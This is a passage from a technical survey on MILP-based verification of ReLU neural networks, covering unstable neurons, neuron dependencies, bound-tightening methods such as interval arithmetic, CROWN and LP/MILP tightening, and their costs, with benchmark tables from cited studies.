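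The verifier can ignore a wrong label if the upper bound on its score is below the lower bound of another output. If that output is the correct label, the ignored label can never have the highest score. If it is another wrong label, the ignored label might still score above the correct one, but then the other wrong label does too. Suppose the correct score lies in [1, 6] and two wrong scores lie in [4, 7] and [0, 3]. The verifier can ignore the label with range [0, 3], because every counterexample involving it is also a counterexample for the label with range [4, 7]. If the correct label's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the wrong labels, the image is robust and no search is necessary.

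### The number of unstable neurons and the time to verify

Tjeng and colleagues counted the unstable ReLUs and discarded labels for five classifiers of handwritten MNIST digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the network's worst-case loss, while adversarial training uses inputs found by an attack. All the figures except the total number of ReLUs are averages over the test images.

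| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Labels dropped | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.3 s |
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.7 s |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500, certified by another method | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 312.4 s |

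The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and took 39 times as long. The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064.

A stable neuron adds an equation, which makes each LP somewhat larger but gives the solver nothing to branch on. An unstable neuron doubles the number of state combinations and loosens the relaxation. This is why the number of unstable neurons predicts solving time better than network size does.

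The counts of 121 and 546 include only neurons that stayed unstable after both interval arithmetic and linear programs. Intervals alone would have left at least as many unstable, so these counts don't measure how well intervals work by themselves.

The average times also depend heavily on a minority of difficult images. For both small convolutional networks, the solver settled at least half of the images without branching. At the 95th percentile, it explored no nodes of the search tree for the certified network, but 3,529 for the adversarially trained one.

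The number of unstable neurons can also be a poor guide to how hard a problem is when counterexamples are easy to find. Tjeng and colleagues verified a colour-image classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, about 1,906 of them unstable, in an average of 15 seconds per image. The network misclassifies 73% of the unperturbed test images, so many of the problems were probably easy. In *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) tested their verifier Venus on a digit classifier with perturbations from 0.01 to 0.2. Venus was slowest between 0.05 and 0.07, where the bounds were already loose but counterexamples were not yet common.

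The full MILP is often impractical with hundreds of unstable neurons. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports that even Gurobi generally fails to produce accurate bounds in this case. It uses binary variables only for selected ReLUs and keeps the LP relaxation for the other unstable neurons. Unlike the substitution of stable neurons, this is an approximation, so the result may be inconclusive.

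### Exact compression

Exact compression uses stable neurons to rewrite the network itself as a smaller one that gives the same output for every input in a given domain. A verification result for the smaller network on any region inside that domain therefore also holds for the original.

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam's algorithm deletes inactive neurons and merges fully stable layers. If a whole layer is inactive, the network's output is constant, so the algorithm can remove all the hidden layers. It also combines active neurons whose weights are linearly dependent. For example, let x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], and let a layer have the outputs h1 = x1 + 3, h2 = x2 + 3 and h3 = x1 + x2 + 5. All three neurons are always active, and h3 = h1 + h2 − 1. If a neuron in the next layer computes 2h1 + h2 + 4h3, the algorithm can replace this with 6h1 + 5h2 − 4 and delete h3. This removes a continuous variable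 but no binary variable, because h3 was already stable.

The hard part is finding the stable neurons. The 2020 algorithm solved separate MILPs for each neuron, which took about seven minutes for a network with two layers of 100 neurons. The 2021 version calls the solver only once. It relies on two inputs being enough to prove a neuron unstable, one that activates it and one that doesn't.

The method first runs the training images through the network and records which states each neuron takes. A MILP, with big-M constants from interval arithmetic, then searches for a valid input that puts as many neurons as possible into a state not yet seen. Each solution shortens the list of unseen states. When the solver proves that no valid input can produce any of the remaining states, the neurons still on the list are stable. The method was 83 times as fast as the old one on digit classifiers and 183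 times as fast on colour-image classifiers (both medians).

Serra and colleagues could remove around 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large digit classifiers trained with enough regularisation, which were as accurate as networks trained without it. The unregularised networks hardly shrank. Global compression is therefore likely to achieve little for a verifier given an ordinary network, and most of the savings have to come from neurons that are stable on each small input region.

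A verifier can't assume that a neuron is stable because its state never changes on the training set, since another input that does change its state could be the counterexample. This assumption would be much quicker than proving stability, but when Serra and colleagues tried it, between 0.6% and 1.2% of the supposedly stable neurons changed state on the test set. That may be acceptable for shrinking a network, but not for verifying one.

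*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) gives up exact equivalence with the original network. Its method shifts biases so that neurons that are almost always inactive become always inactive, then removes them. It also merges neurons with similar activation patterns. On a design problem in chemical engineering, this cut computing time by 40% to 50%, and the solutions stayed within 1% of the reference. The reduced network is useful for optimisation, but proofs about it don't carry over to the original network.

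### When one neuron's state determines another's

Some unstable neurons become stable when the solver fixes the state of another neuron. In the small network on the full square, the interval upper bound of h1 + h2 − 2.5 is 1.5, and h1 contributes 2 to it. If the neuron x1 + x2 is inactive, h1 is 0 and the upper bound falls to 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the second-layer neuron must also be inactive.

The same holds with h2 in place of h1, and for the neuron h1 + h2 − 3.5, which gives four implications in all. Only 7 of the 16 combinations of states satisfy them. If both first-layer neurons are active, the two unstable neurons in the second layer can take any of their four combinations. For each of the other three combinations in the first layer, both second-layer neurons must be inactive.

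Botoeva and colleagues call these implications dependencies. Each one alone rules out a quarter of all state combinations. To find them between consecutive layers, let u be an upper bound on a neuron's output, w its weight into a next-layer neuron, and L and U the next-layer neuron's bounds.

- If U − w·u ≤ 0, the next neuron is inactive whenever the first is inactive.
- If L − w·u ≥ 0, the next neuron is active whenever the first is inactive. For an unstable neuron, this requires a negative weight.

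Knowing that the first neuron is active doesn't help this test, because its output can still be anywhere from 0 to u.

Dependencies also occur within a layer. Suppose two neurons have pre-activations x1 − 0.5 and x1 + 0.5, with x1 in [−1, 1]. Both are unstable, but if the first is active, so is the second. Botoeva and colleagues detect such dependencies by setting each pre-activation to zero in turn and bounding the other.

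Venus adds each dependency to the MILP as a linear constraint on the binary variables. If δ₁ belongs to the first neuron and δ₂ to the second, "inactive implies inactive" becomes δ₂ ≤ δ₁, and "inactive implies active" becomes δ₂ ≥ 1 − δ₁. Venus looks for dependencies during the search because fixing neuron states in a branch tightens the remaining bounds and so creates new dependencies. This analysis takes time, and Venus was fastest when it ran it at only about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 points where the solver allowed it to add constraints.

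Botoeva and colleagues tested the effect of dependencies on 100 images with a digit classifier that had two layers of 512 neurons. On the images that every configuration solved, the average time fell from 38 seconds with plain big-M to 26 seconds with dependencies. Both configurations solved 98 images. Adding Anderson and colleagues' cuts instead of dependencies reduced the average time by only about 2 seconds, but allowed the verifier to solve all 100 images.

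The constraints leave the binary variables in the MILP, but Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021) remove them in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*. Their verifier, Venus2, finds the neuron whose state determines the states of the most other neurons and splits the problem on it. In each subproblem, it replaces that neuron and the neurons it determines with linear expressions. After a few such splits, it passes the smaller MILPs to the solver.

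On a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons and perturbations of 0.05, Venus2 solved all 25 problems within 30 minutes each, while Venus solved 3. Venus2 still solved 18 when it chose the neurons to split on at random. Most of the improvement seems to come from splitting the problem into simpler MILPs, and the rest from choosing the neurons by their dependencies. On easy problems, the overhead of splitting outweighs the time it saves, so Venus2 starts splitting only after the solver has explored a set number of nodes without finishing.

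Dependencies can be especially useful when the region is too large for many neurons to be stable. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) presents VHAGaR, which verifies robustness over the whole input domain instead of around one image. Its MILP contains two copies of the network, one for an input and one for its perturbed version. If the perturbation can only brighten pixels and a first-layer neuron has no negative weights, the neuron's pre-activation is at least as high in the perturbed copy as in the original, so if it is active in the original, it is also active in the perturbed copy. VHAGaR propagates such relations through the layers where the weights preserve or reverse them, and can also derive relations from the neurons' bounds or by solving further MILPs.

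## Choosing how far to tighten the bounds

Interval arithmetic leaves the small network with four binary variables. Tighter bounds would remove two of them, because the neurons h1 + h2 − 2.5 and h1 + h2 − 3.5 are always inactive. A verifier can compute tighter bounds in several ways, from a few more matrix products to a separate MILP for each bound.

All these procedures find an upper bound on a neuron's pre-activation by maximising it over a set of values for the earlier neurons. The set must contain every combination of values that an allowed input can produce. The smallest such set gives the exact bound but is hard to optimise over, while a larger and simpler set gives a valid bound faster. If one set contains another, the maximum over the larger set is at least as high, so checking whether one set contains the other is usually enough to tell which procedure is tighter.

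Tjeng and colleagues describe two ways to enlarge the set. The first cuts the network at an earlier layer and lets each of that layer's outputs vary freely within its interval. The second relaxes the ReLUs by letting their binary variables take fractional values. Interval arithmetic cuts the network immediately before the neuron. LP-based tightening keeps all the earlier layers but relaxes every ReLU, and MILP-based tightening uses neither simplification.

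### Carrying linear bounds back to the input

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how neurons depend on the inputs without calling a solver. Its best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. To bound a neuron from above, CROWN takes these steps:

1. Write the pre-activation as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
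2. Replace each output that has a positive weight with a line above its ReLU, and each output that has a negative weight with a line below it. The result is a linear function of the previous layer's pre-activations, and it is never smaller than the original.
3. Substitute the formula for those pre-activations and collect the terms. This gives a linear function of the outputs one layer further back.
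4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Maximise this function over the input box by taking the upper end of every input with a positive coefficient and the lower end of every input with a negative one.

To compute a lower bound, CROWN swaps the lines in step 2 and minimises in step 5. The line above an unstable ReLU is the top edge of its triangle, u(a − l)/(u − l). A stable neuron needs no approximation. Since the lines depend on l and u, CROWN has to finish one layer's bounds before it starts on the next.

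In the small network, both first-layer neurons have bounds [−2, 2] and both weights in h1 + h2 are positive. The upper lines are

h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1

h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1

Their sum is x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The x2 terms cancel because CROWN adds the two functions before maximising. Interval arithmetic maximises h1 and h2 separately, using x2 = 1 for h1 and x2 = −1 for h2, and so gets 4.

With an upper bound of 3 on h1 + h2, the neuron h1 + h2 − 3.5 is at most −0.5 and no longer needs a binary variable. The neuron h1 + h2 − 2.5 still needs one because its upper bound, 0.5, is positive, so three binary variables remain in total.

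The extra work CROWN does compared with interval arithmetic grows with the width and depth of the network. If every layer has 256 neurons, interval arithmetic needs about 512 multiplications to compute a neuron's two bounds. CROWN needs 256², or 65,536, to carry one bound back through one layer. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues put CROWN's total time on the order of m²n³. Interval arithmetic takes time on the order of mn².

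### Choosing the lower lines

Any line αa with a slope α from 0 to 1 is a valid lower bound for an unstable ReLU, because it never exceeds max(a, 0). Fast-Lin, an earlier method than CROWN, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN adapts the slope to each neuron, usually setting it to 1 if the neuron's range is mostly positive and 0 if it is mostly negative.

The choice of slopes can greatly affect the bound. For the lower bound on h1 + h2, slopes of 0 give 0, which is exact. Slopes of ½ give x1, which can be as low as −1, and slopes of 1 give 2x1, which can be as low as −2. CROWN is therefore not always tighter than interval arithmetic, which gives 0 without any choice of slopes.

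A later method, α-CROWN, treats the slopes as parameters and optimises them together by gradient descent. The best slope may lie strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the first layer also contains a neuron with pre-activation x1 + 1. It is always active, so its output is h3 = x1 + 1. Let a second-layer neuron compute h1 + h2 − h3. With slopes α1 and α2 for the two unstable neurons, its lower bound is the minimum over the box of

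(α1 + α2 − 1)x1 + (α1 − α2)x2 − 1

Every combination of slopes 0 and 1 gives a bound of −2. With both slopes at ½, the terms in x1 and x2 vanish and the bound is −1. This bound is exact, because the neuron's pre-activation is −1 at x1 = x2 = 0.

Every choice of slopes in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any step. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) extends this to relaxations with extra constraints that link several neurons. Each extra constraint gets a multiplier, and any permitted slopes with any non-negative multipliers give a lower bound on the LP's minimum.

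CROWN's linear bounds suit a box, where each input varies independently. In a ball, defined by a limit on Euclidean distance, the inputs can't all reach their extremes together. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses this restriction to tighten the linear bounds by a factor of up to √n for n neurons. For −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) on the unit disc, ordinary propagation gives the lower bound −(x1 + x2)/2 − 1, and SDP-CROWN improves the constant from −1 to about −0.71. On a box, the ordinary linear bound for this function is already the tightest possible.

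### Solving a linear program for each bound

Optimisation-based bound tightening (OBBT) leaves the maximisation to a solver. The LP version optimises over the input box and the relaxed constraints of all the earlier layers. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, use it when they look for the smallest change to a person's data that would reverse a network's decision, for example on a loan. They process each layer as follows:

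1. Add the layer's weights and biases to the LP, with starting intervals computed from the previous layer's tightened bounds.
2. For each neuron, solve one LP to maximise the pre-activation and another to minimise it.
3. Add the triangle constraints for the layer's ReLUs, using the new bounds, and move on to the next layer.

Tighter triangle relaxations in earlier layers help tighten the bounds in later ones, but the LPs also grow with depth. *DCEmbed* (2026), which studies optimisation over trained networks, still uses OBBT in this layer order as a baseline.

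In the small network, the LP's constraints include the two upper lines that CROWN added together, so its maximum can't exceed 3. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both pre-activations are 1 and the triangles allow h1 = h2 = 1.5. The LP therefore reaches 3, the same bound as CROWN's.

Given the same bounds on the earlier layers, the LP is never looser than CROWN, because every line that CROWN uses follows from the triangle constraints. The constraints also keep every output within its interval, so the LP is never looser than interval arithmetic either. Sosnin and Tsay note that α-CROWN, which adjusts its slopes by gradient steps, gives the same bounds as the LP if the slopes converge fully.

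The LP bound also depends on how the model encodes the ReLUs. Since x1 is at most 1, h1 can't exceed 1 + x2, and likewise h2 can't exceed 1 − x2. Adding these gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, the exact bound. Anderson and colleagues' family of inequalities for a single neuron includes both constraints, but the triangle relaxation implies neither. With their encoding, an LP is enough to show that the neuron with input h1 + h2 − 2.5 is always inactive.

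This example qualifies a claim in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) that any procedure tighter than LP-based OBBT must explicitly consider the binary variables. The claim holds for relaxations that treat a ReLU as a function of its pre-activation alone. A relaxation that also uses the ranges of the neuron's individual inputs can give tighter bounds while remaining an LP. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) presents two verification algorithms built on such a relaxation, one that solves LPs and one that propagates bounds.

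### Keeping the binary variables

If the binary variables have to be 0 or 1, OBBT finds the exact range of a neuron. For h1 + h2, the solver has four cases to consider:

| Active first-layer neurons | Value of h1 + h2 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x1 | 2 |
| Only x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| Only x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The maximum of h1 + h2 is 2, so the neuron with input h1 + h2 − 2.5 never receives more than −0.5 and is always inactive. Only the two first-layer neurons still need binary variables.

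Computing such bounds is NP-hard, as Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) point out in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*. The MILPs also grow with depth, because a neuron's subproblem contains a binary variable for every unstable neuron in the layers before it. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* therefore describes the relaxed problem as the usual choice.

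The solver doesn't have to finish, though. While it maximises, it tracks the highest value found so far and an upper bound that it has proved. In the example, it might find the input (1, 1), where h1 + h2 = 2, when it has proved only that the sum is at most 3. A verifier that stops the solver there has to use 3. The true maximum is 2, but the solver hasn't yet ruled out a higher value. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the proven bound is valid at any time and tightens as the search goes on, although Cheng and colleagues had doubted that unfinished solves were useful.

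Zhao and colleagues stop each subproblem after 30 seconds because they observed that many bounds barely improve after that. They also stop as soon as the proven upper bound falls to zero or the proven lower bound rises above zero, since the neuron is then stable. For h1 + h2 − 2.5, the solver could stop once it had proved that h1 + h2 is at most 2.5.

If the solver returns no proven bound, Badilla and colleagues use what they call a naive bound. This is the largest output bound in the previous layer times the largest sum of absolute weights of any neuron, plus the largest absolute bias. In the small network it equals 2 × 2 + 4.5 = 8.5 for all four second-layer neurons, so it cannot show that h1 + h2 − 4.5 is always negative, although interval arithmetic can. Their results for naive bounds therefore understate what interval arithmetic can do.

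### MILPs over a few layers at a time

A verifier can keep the MILPs small by cutting the network a few layers before the neuron being bounded. Zhao and colleagues do this with a moving window of layers, which they call a rolling horizon. With a window of two layers, the subproblem for a neuron in the fourth layer starts from the second layer's outputs, each within its known interval. It encodes the third layer's ReLUs exactly and maximises the neuron's pre-activation. The next window starts one layer later and uses the bounds just computed.

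A window of one layer contains only the neuron's own weighted sum, so it gives the interval bound. A window that reaches back to the input gives full MILP-based OBBT. A window of intermediate length captures conflicts among the neurons inside it but misses those in earlier layers. Lengthening the window never loosens the bounds if the solver finishes.

Sosnin and Tsay test the variant with a single layer in each subproblem, which they call layer-wise OBBT. For a network of fixed width, its running time grows linearly with depth, while that of full MILP-based OBBT grows exponentially. The difference matters for their controller problems, which chain several copies of a network.

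Windows can be too short. On one difficult digit-classification problem, Zhao and colleagues found that a two-layer window made no neurons stable in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a three-layer window made almost as many stable as a window reaching back to the input. They used windows of two, three and five layers for networks with three, five and seven layers respectively.

The resulting bounds were compared with those from interval arithmetic and linear bound propagation on 85 problems, using networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer. The figures are averages.

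| Method | Stable neurons | Unstable neurons | Width of the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 122 | 634 | 2,028 |
| CROWN | 454 | 302 | 96 |
| α-CROWN | 487 | 269 | 54 |
| MILP, all earlier layers | 654 | 102 | 12.9 |
| MILP, moving window | 654 | 102 | 12.4 |

The largest improvement came from replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN, which cut the average bound width by a factor of about 21. The moving window gave slightly tighter bounds than the full MILPs, which in theory it can't. This is probably because the solver makes more progress on a smaller problem within the 30-second limit. The full MILPs' bounds still gave a better LP relaxation of the property. Its lower bound on the output averaged −0.64, compared with −24.77 using the window's bounds. A lower bound above zero would have proved the property.

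Badilla and colleagues found that LP and MILP bounds were usually very similar on 96 digit classifiers. In the worst case, a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, the LP bound was twice the MILP bound, and the relative gap grew exponentially from layer to layer. They had trained all their networks with regularisation and then removed small weights, which may partly explain why the differences were so much smaller than the fourfold gap Zhao and colleagues found between α-CROWN and MILP bounds. LP bounds can therefore be close to the exact bounds on some networks, but this isn't guaranteed.

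### Which bounds are at least as tight

The table below orders the procedures, assuming they all start from the same bounds on the earlier layers and every solver runs to completion.

| Procedure | Work for one bound | Upper bound on h1 + h2 | Never looser than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | One product per incoming weight | 4 | |
| CROWN | One pass back to the input | 3 | |
| α-CROWN, fully converged | One pass back per gradient step | 3 | Interval arithmetic, CROWN |
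| LP-based OBBT with triangles | One LP | 3 | Interval arithmetic, CROWN, α-CROWN |
| LP-based OBBT with the ideal encoding | One LP, plus cuts | 2 | LP-based OBBT with triangles |
| MILP over a window | One MILP of limited depth | 2 | Interval arithmetic, shorter windows |
| MILP over all earlier layers | One MILP that grows with depth | 2 | All of the above |

Neither interval arithmetic nor CROWN always gives the tighter bound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter value each time. The same is true of windowed MILPs and LPs, because the LP includes layers that the window leaves out but only approximates their ReLUs.

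Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, studied including the layers after the neuron as well when computing its bounds. This helps only if the problem also restricts the network's output. In their tests on ten random networks with 50 hidden neurons, the average distance between the bounds without a useful output restriction was 3.66 for interval arithmetic, 1.94 for LPs and 1.26 for MILPs.

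Requiring the output to be exactly 0 tightened the bounds by 24% for the MILPs that kept every layer exact. It tightened them by just over 1% for the LPs and for MILPs that relaxed the neuron's own layer and the later ones.

A verifier can also restrict the output, because a counterexample must make the output negative. Bounds computed under this restriction would hold only for counterexamples, which is enough to prove that none exists. But Grimstad and Andersson's results suggest that restricting the output does little to tighten bounds on earlier layers, and that a verifier would have to solve the largest MILPs to benefit much.

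### Progressive tightening

No verifier needs the tightest bounds on every neuron. Once the bounds show that a ReLU is stable, an equation replaces it, and better bounds can't improve that equation. Tjeng and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that tries the cheapest procedure first. For each ReLU it works as follows:

1. List the available procedures from cheapest to dearest. Set the best known lower bound to −∞ and the best known upper bound to ∞.
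2. Compute an upper bound with the next procedure on the list, and keep it if it is lower than the best so far.
3. If the best upper bound is at most 0, stop. The neuron is always inactive.
4. Compute a lower bound with the same procedure, and keep it if it is higher than the best so far.
5. If the best lower bound is at least 0, stop. The neuron is always active.
6. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the next procedure. If none remains, the neuron gets a binary variable, and the two best bounds become its big-M constants.

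The second layer of the small network shows how much work this avoids. Suppose the list contains interval arithmetic, triangle LPs and MILPs.

| Pre-activation | Interval arithmetic | LP | MILP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 + h2 | Upper 4, lower 0 | | | Always active |
| h1 + h2 − 2.5 | Upper 1.5, lower −2.5 | Upper 0.5, lower −2.5 | Upper −0.5 | Always inactive |
| h1 + h2 − 3.5 | Upper 0.5, lower −3.5 | Upper −0.5 | | Always inactive |
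| h1 + h2 − 4.5 | Upper −0.5 | | | Always inactive |

The algorithm solves three LPs and one MILP. Computing both bounds of all four neurons directly would take eight LPs or eight MILPs. The algorithm never computes a lower bound for h1 + h2 − 4.5, and doesn't need one, because the equation y = 0 contains no big-M constants.

Tjeng and colleagues' own list of bounding procedures ended with LPs. With that list, h1 + h2 − 2.5 would keep its binary variable because the LP doesn't settle the neuron's state, but the LP would still help by reducing the upper constant from 1.5 to 0.5 and the area of the neuron's triangle from 1.875 to 0.625.

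Stopping early leaves h1 + h2 with an upper bound of 4, although an LP would have lowered it to 3, and interval arithmetic in the next layer would start from the looser value. If LPs are the last procedure on the list, this leads to a few extra LPs at worst, because every later LP contains the exact equation for this neuron and can recover the tighter bound. In Tjeng and colleagues' experiment on a digit classifier, the solver explored 1.91 nodes per image on average with or without progressive tightening, so stopping early hadn't weakened the MILP. Progressive tightening roughly halved the time spent computing bounds.

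The same idea works for a maximum, where only the inputs that the bounds haven't yet ruled out go on to the next procedure.

The authors suggest adding procedures between interval arithmetic and LPs, and linear bound propagation is one such procedure. In the small network, CROWN's upper bound of 3 on h1 + h2 would show that h1 + h2 − 3.5 is always negative before the verifier solved any LPs.

### Order, parallel runs and reuse

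A verifier tightens the layers from first to last, because each relaxation depends on the bounds of earlier layers. The order within a layer hardly matters. If a subproblem contains only earlier layers, neurons in the same layer don't affect each other's bounds. Plate and colleagues report that Rössig and Petkovic compared several ways of ordering the neurons in 2021 and found no advantage over a simple fixed order.

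The subproblems of a layer can therefore run in parallel. Zhao and colleagues used 512 processor threads, two for each of a layer's 256 neurons. With a limit of 30 seconds each for the maximum and the minimum, no layer took much more than a minute. Solving the subproblems one at a time under the same limit could take more than four hours per layer.

A verifier can also reuse bounds across queries. Bounds that are valid on a region are valid on every part of it, so bounds computed for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel also hold for changes of up to 0.05. Grimstad and Andersson compute their bounds once and store them for later optimisation problems with the same network, which suits applications where the input region stays the same.

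Reusing bounds across images works badly for robustness checks. When Tjeng and colleagues used bounds computed for all possible images instead of new ones for each image, the average number of branch-and-bound nodes explored rose from 1.91 to about 650. Stored bounds could still be a starting point for progressive tightening, and a neuron that is stable for all images would need no further tightening.

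### What the solver's presolve already does

A MILP solver also tightens bounds itself. Before the search begins, its presolve stage simplifies the model, partly by applying interval reasoning to one constraint at a time. Grimstad and Andersson call this feasibility-based bound tightening.

Reasoning forwards gives the ordinary interval bounds, but the reasoning also works backwards. If h1 + h2 must be at least 2.5 and h2 is at most 2, then h1 must be at least 0.5.

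The backward direction becomes useful once the solver branches. Suppose it takes the branch where h1 + h2 − 2.5 is active. Then h1 and h2 must both be at least 0.5, so both first-layer neurons are active and h1 + h2 equals 2x1. Since 2x1 can't reach 2.5, the LP for this branch has no solution and the solver discards it. The solver had to branch on the neuron to establish that it is inactive.

Presolve can derive interval bounds by itself, so supplying them may add little. Grimstad and Andersson give this as a likely reason why tighter procedures brought no benefit on their smallest networks. They also leave all further tightening during the search to the solver. But reasoning about one constraint at a time can't detect that the x2 terms in h1 + h2 cancel, so a modeller who wants something tighter than interval bounds at the start generally has to compute it separately.

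### Hardware and the choice of layers

Linear bound propagation consists mostly of matrix products, which a graphics processor (GPU) can compute for many neurons at once. LP solvers run mainly on CPUs. *Fit-LRP* (2026), which verifies safety properties of computer-controlled physical systems, combines the two by taking intermediate bounds from existing methods and using linear programming only for the final linear bound. It lists the mismatch between GPU-based intermediate bounds and CPU-based LPs as an open problem for larger systems. For now, α-CROWN is the practical way to get close to LP bounds on a GPU.

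A verifier can also use different procedures in different layers, but researchers disagree about which layers should get the tighter methods. Badilla and colleagues suggest naive bounds in the first layers, LPs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest layers, where the LP bounds are loosest. Sosnin and Tsay suggest tight methods in the early layers and faster ones in later layers. Early subproblems are small, and a tighter bound there improves the bounds in every later layer.

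Sosnin and Tsay's order seems the better default for a deep network, since the MILPs that Badilla and colleagues would reserve for the last layers are the hardest to solve. Neither group tested its proposed combination. Sosnin and Tsay also propose running linear bound propagation before OBBT, so that the solver starts from tighter triangle relaxations. This should help whichever layers get the slower bounding method.

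## When tighter bounds repay their cost and when interval bounds suffice

Tightening moves work from one phase of verification to the other. The verifier spends more build time, computing bounds and setting up the problem, to reduce the solve time, which is how long the search takes afterwards. If one set of bounds serves n queries, the total time is

B + nS

where B is the build time and S is the average solve time per query. With interval arithmetic, B is close to zero and S is usually large. A tighter procedure repays its cost when its extra build time is less than n times the solve time it saves per query.

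Tightening bounds can save little time on a problem that is already quick to solve, so it is worthwhile mainly on hard problems or over many queries. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different kind of network and preprocessing. The preprocessing took longer than the MILPs on the smallest benchmarks and was negligible on the three largest.

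### A network whose MILPs are nearly free

Tjeng and colleagues removed their verifier's optimisations one at a time to measure what each contributed. They used the small certified digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and let each pixel change by up to 0.1. The machine had eight virtual 2.2 GHz processors and 8 GB of memory, and Gurobi 7.5.2 had up to 1,200 seconds to solve each image's MILP. The times below are average seconds per image.

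| Version | Build | Solve | Total | Build time as share of total | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 98% | 0% |
| LPs without an interval pass first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 99% | 0% |
| Bounds for the whole input domain | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 3% | 0.47% |
| Symmetric constants | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 | 97% | 3% |

The interval pass saves about 4.2 seconds per image, nearly all of it build time, so it is worth running here even though the verifier later computes tighter bounds.

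In the third version, the verifier reuses bounds that hold for every possible image. This saves about 2 seconds of build time per image but adds 56 seconds of solve time. The build time in the table also leaves out the 3,593 seconds that the verifier spent computing the reusable bounds. That adds only 0.36 seconds per image over the 10,000 images of the test set, but about an hour for someone verifying a single image. New bounds for each image are better in both cases.

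Symmetric constants made the verifier about 1,300 times slower, and most of the extra time went into computing bounds. The LPs that compute the bounds contain the same ReLU constraints as the final MILP, so symmetric constants loosen those LPs too. More neurons in later layers then need LPs, which is probably why the build time rose so much. Interval arithmetic doesn't use the ReLU constraints, so if a verifier used it alone, symmetric constants would increase only the solve time. That increase could still be large, since the solve time in this test rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds.

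None of the four versions used interval bounds alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the LPs were worth the 3.4 seconds they took. To beat the full verifier, a version with only interval bounds would have had to solve the MILPs in about 3.5 seconds on average.

### Larger classifiers and 512 processor threads

Zhao and colleagues tested interval bounds alone on the same 85 digit-classification problems, taken from the verification competition's benchmarks, that they used to compare bound widths. They passed each set of bounds to Gurobi 10.0.2, with a total limit of 20 minutes for computing the bounds and solving. They computed the interval and linear bounds on a V100 graphics processor and the MILP-based bounds on 512 CPU threads.

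| Bounds | Stable neurons | Problems settled | Build (s) | Solve (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 122 | 37 | 3.5 | 708.6 | 712.1 |
| CROWN | 454 | 62 | 3.5 | 345.9 | 349.4 |
| α-CROWN | 487 | 61 | 4.9 | 340.7 | 345.7 |
| MILP, all earlier layers | 654 | 79 | 121.2 | 81.1 | 202.3 |
| MILP, moving window | 654 | 80 | 90.2 | 64.7 | 154.9 |

The stable and unstable neurons add up to about 756 per problem, which matches the number of hidden neurons if the first hidden layer, where interval bounds are already exact, is excluded. In the later layers, interval arithmetic proved about 16% of the neurons stable, CROWN 60% and the MILPs 86%.

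CROWN settled 25 more problems than interval arithmetic with the same build time of 3.5 seconds. Since CROWN does far more arithmetic, fixed overheads probably took up most of that time. On this hardware, interval bounds were looser but no faster. The lower bound from the LP relaxation of the property averaged −25,232 with interval bounds and −1,169 with CROWN's.

Compared with CROWN, MILP bounds from all earlier layers added about 118 seconds of build time and saved about 265 seconds of solve time. This gain depends on the hardware. Using 512 threads for 121 seconds amounts to up to 17 hours of single-thread work, so the same bounds could take up to 32 minutes on a server with 32 threads, longer than the whole time limit. They would take less time if many of the 512 threads finished early.

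The fast methods settled more problems under short time limits, but the MILP-based methods overtook them as the limit grew. Assuming the table's averages count each timeout as 1,200 seconds, settled problems took about 79 seconds on average with interval bounds, 34 with CROWN, 10 with α-CROWN and 126 with full MILP bounds. These averages cover different sets of problems, and the MILP set includes harder ones, but a verifier that takes two minutes to compute bounds can't settle even an easy problem in ten seconds. The early lead seems to come more from linear bound propagation than from interval arithmetic, which was slower even on the fewer problems it settled.

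On the hardest problems, tighter bounds can determine whether the verifier reaches an answer. Zhao and colleagues used the moving window to solve, within five minutes, a problem that no exact verifier in the competition had solved.

### How many queries it takes to recover the cost

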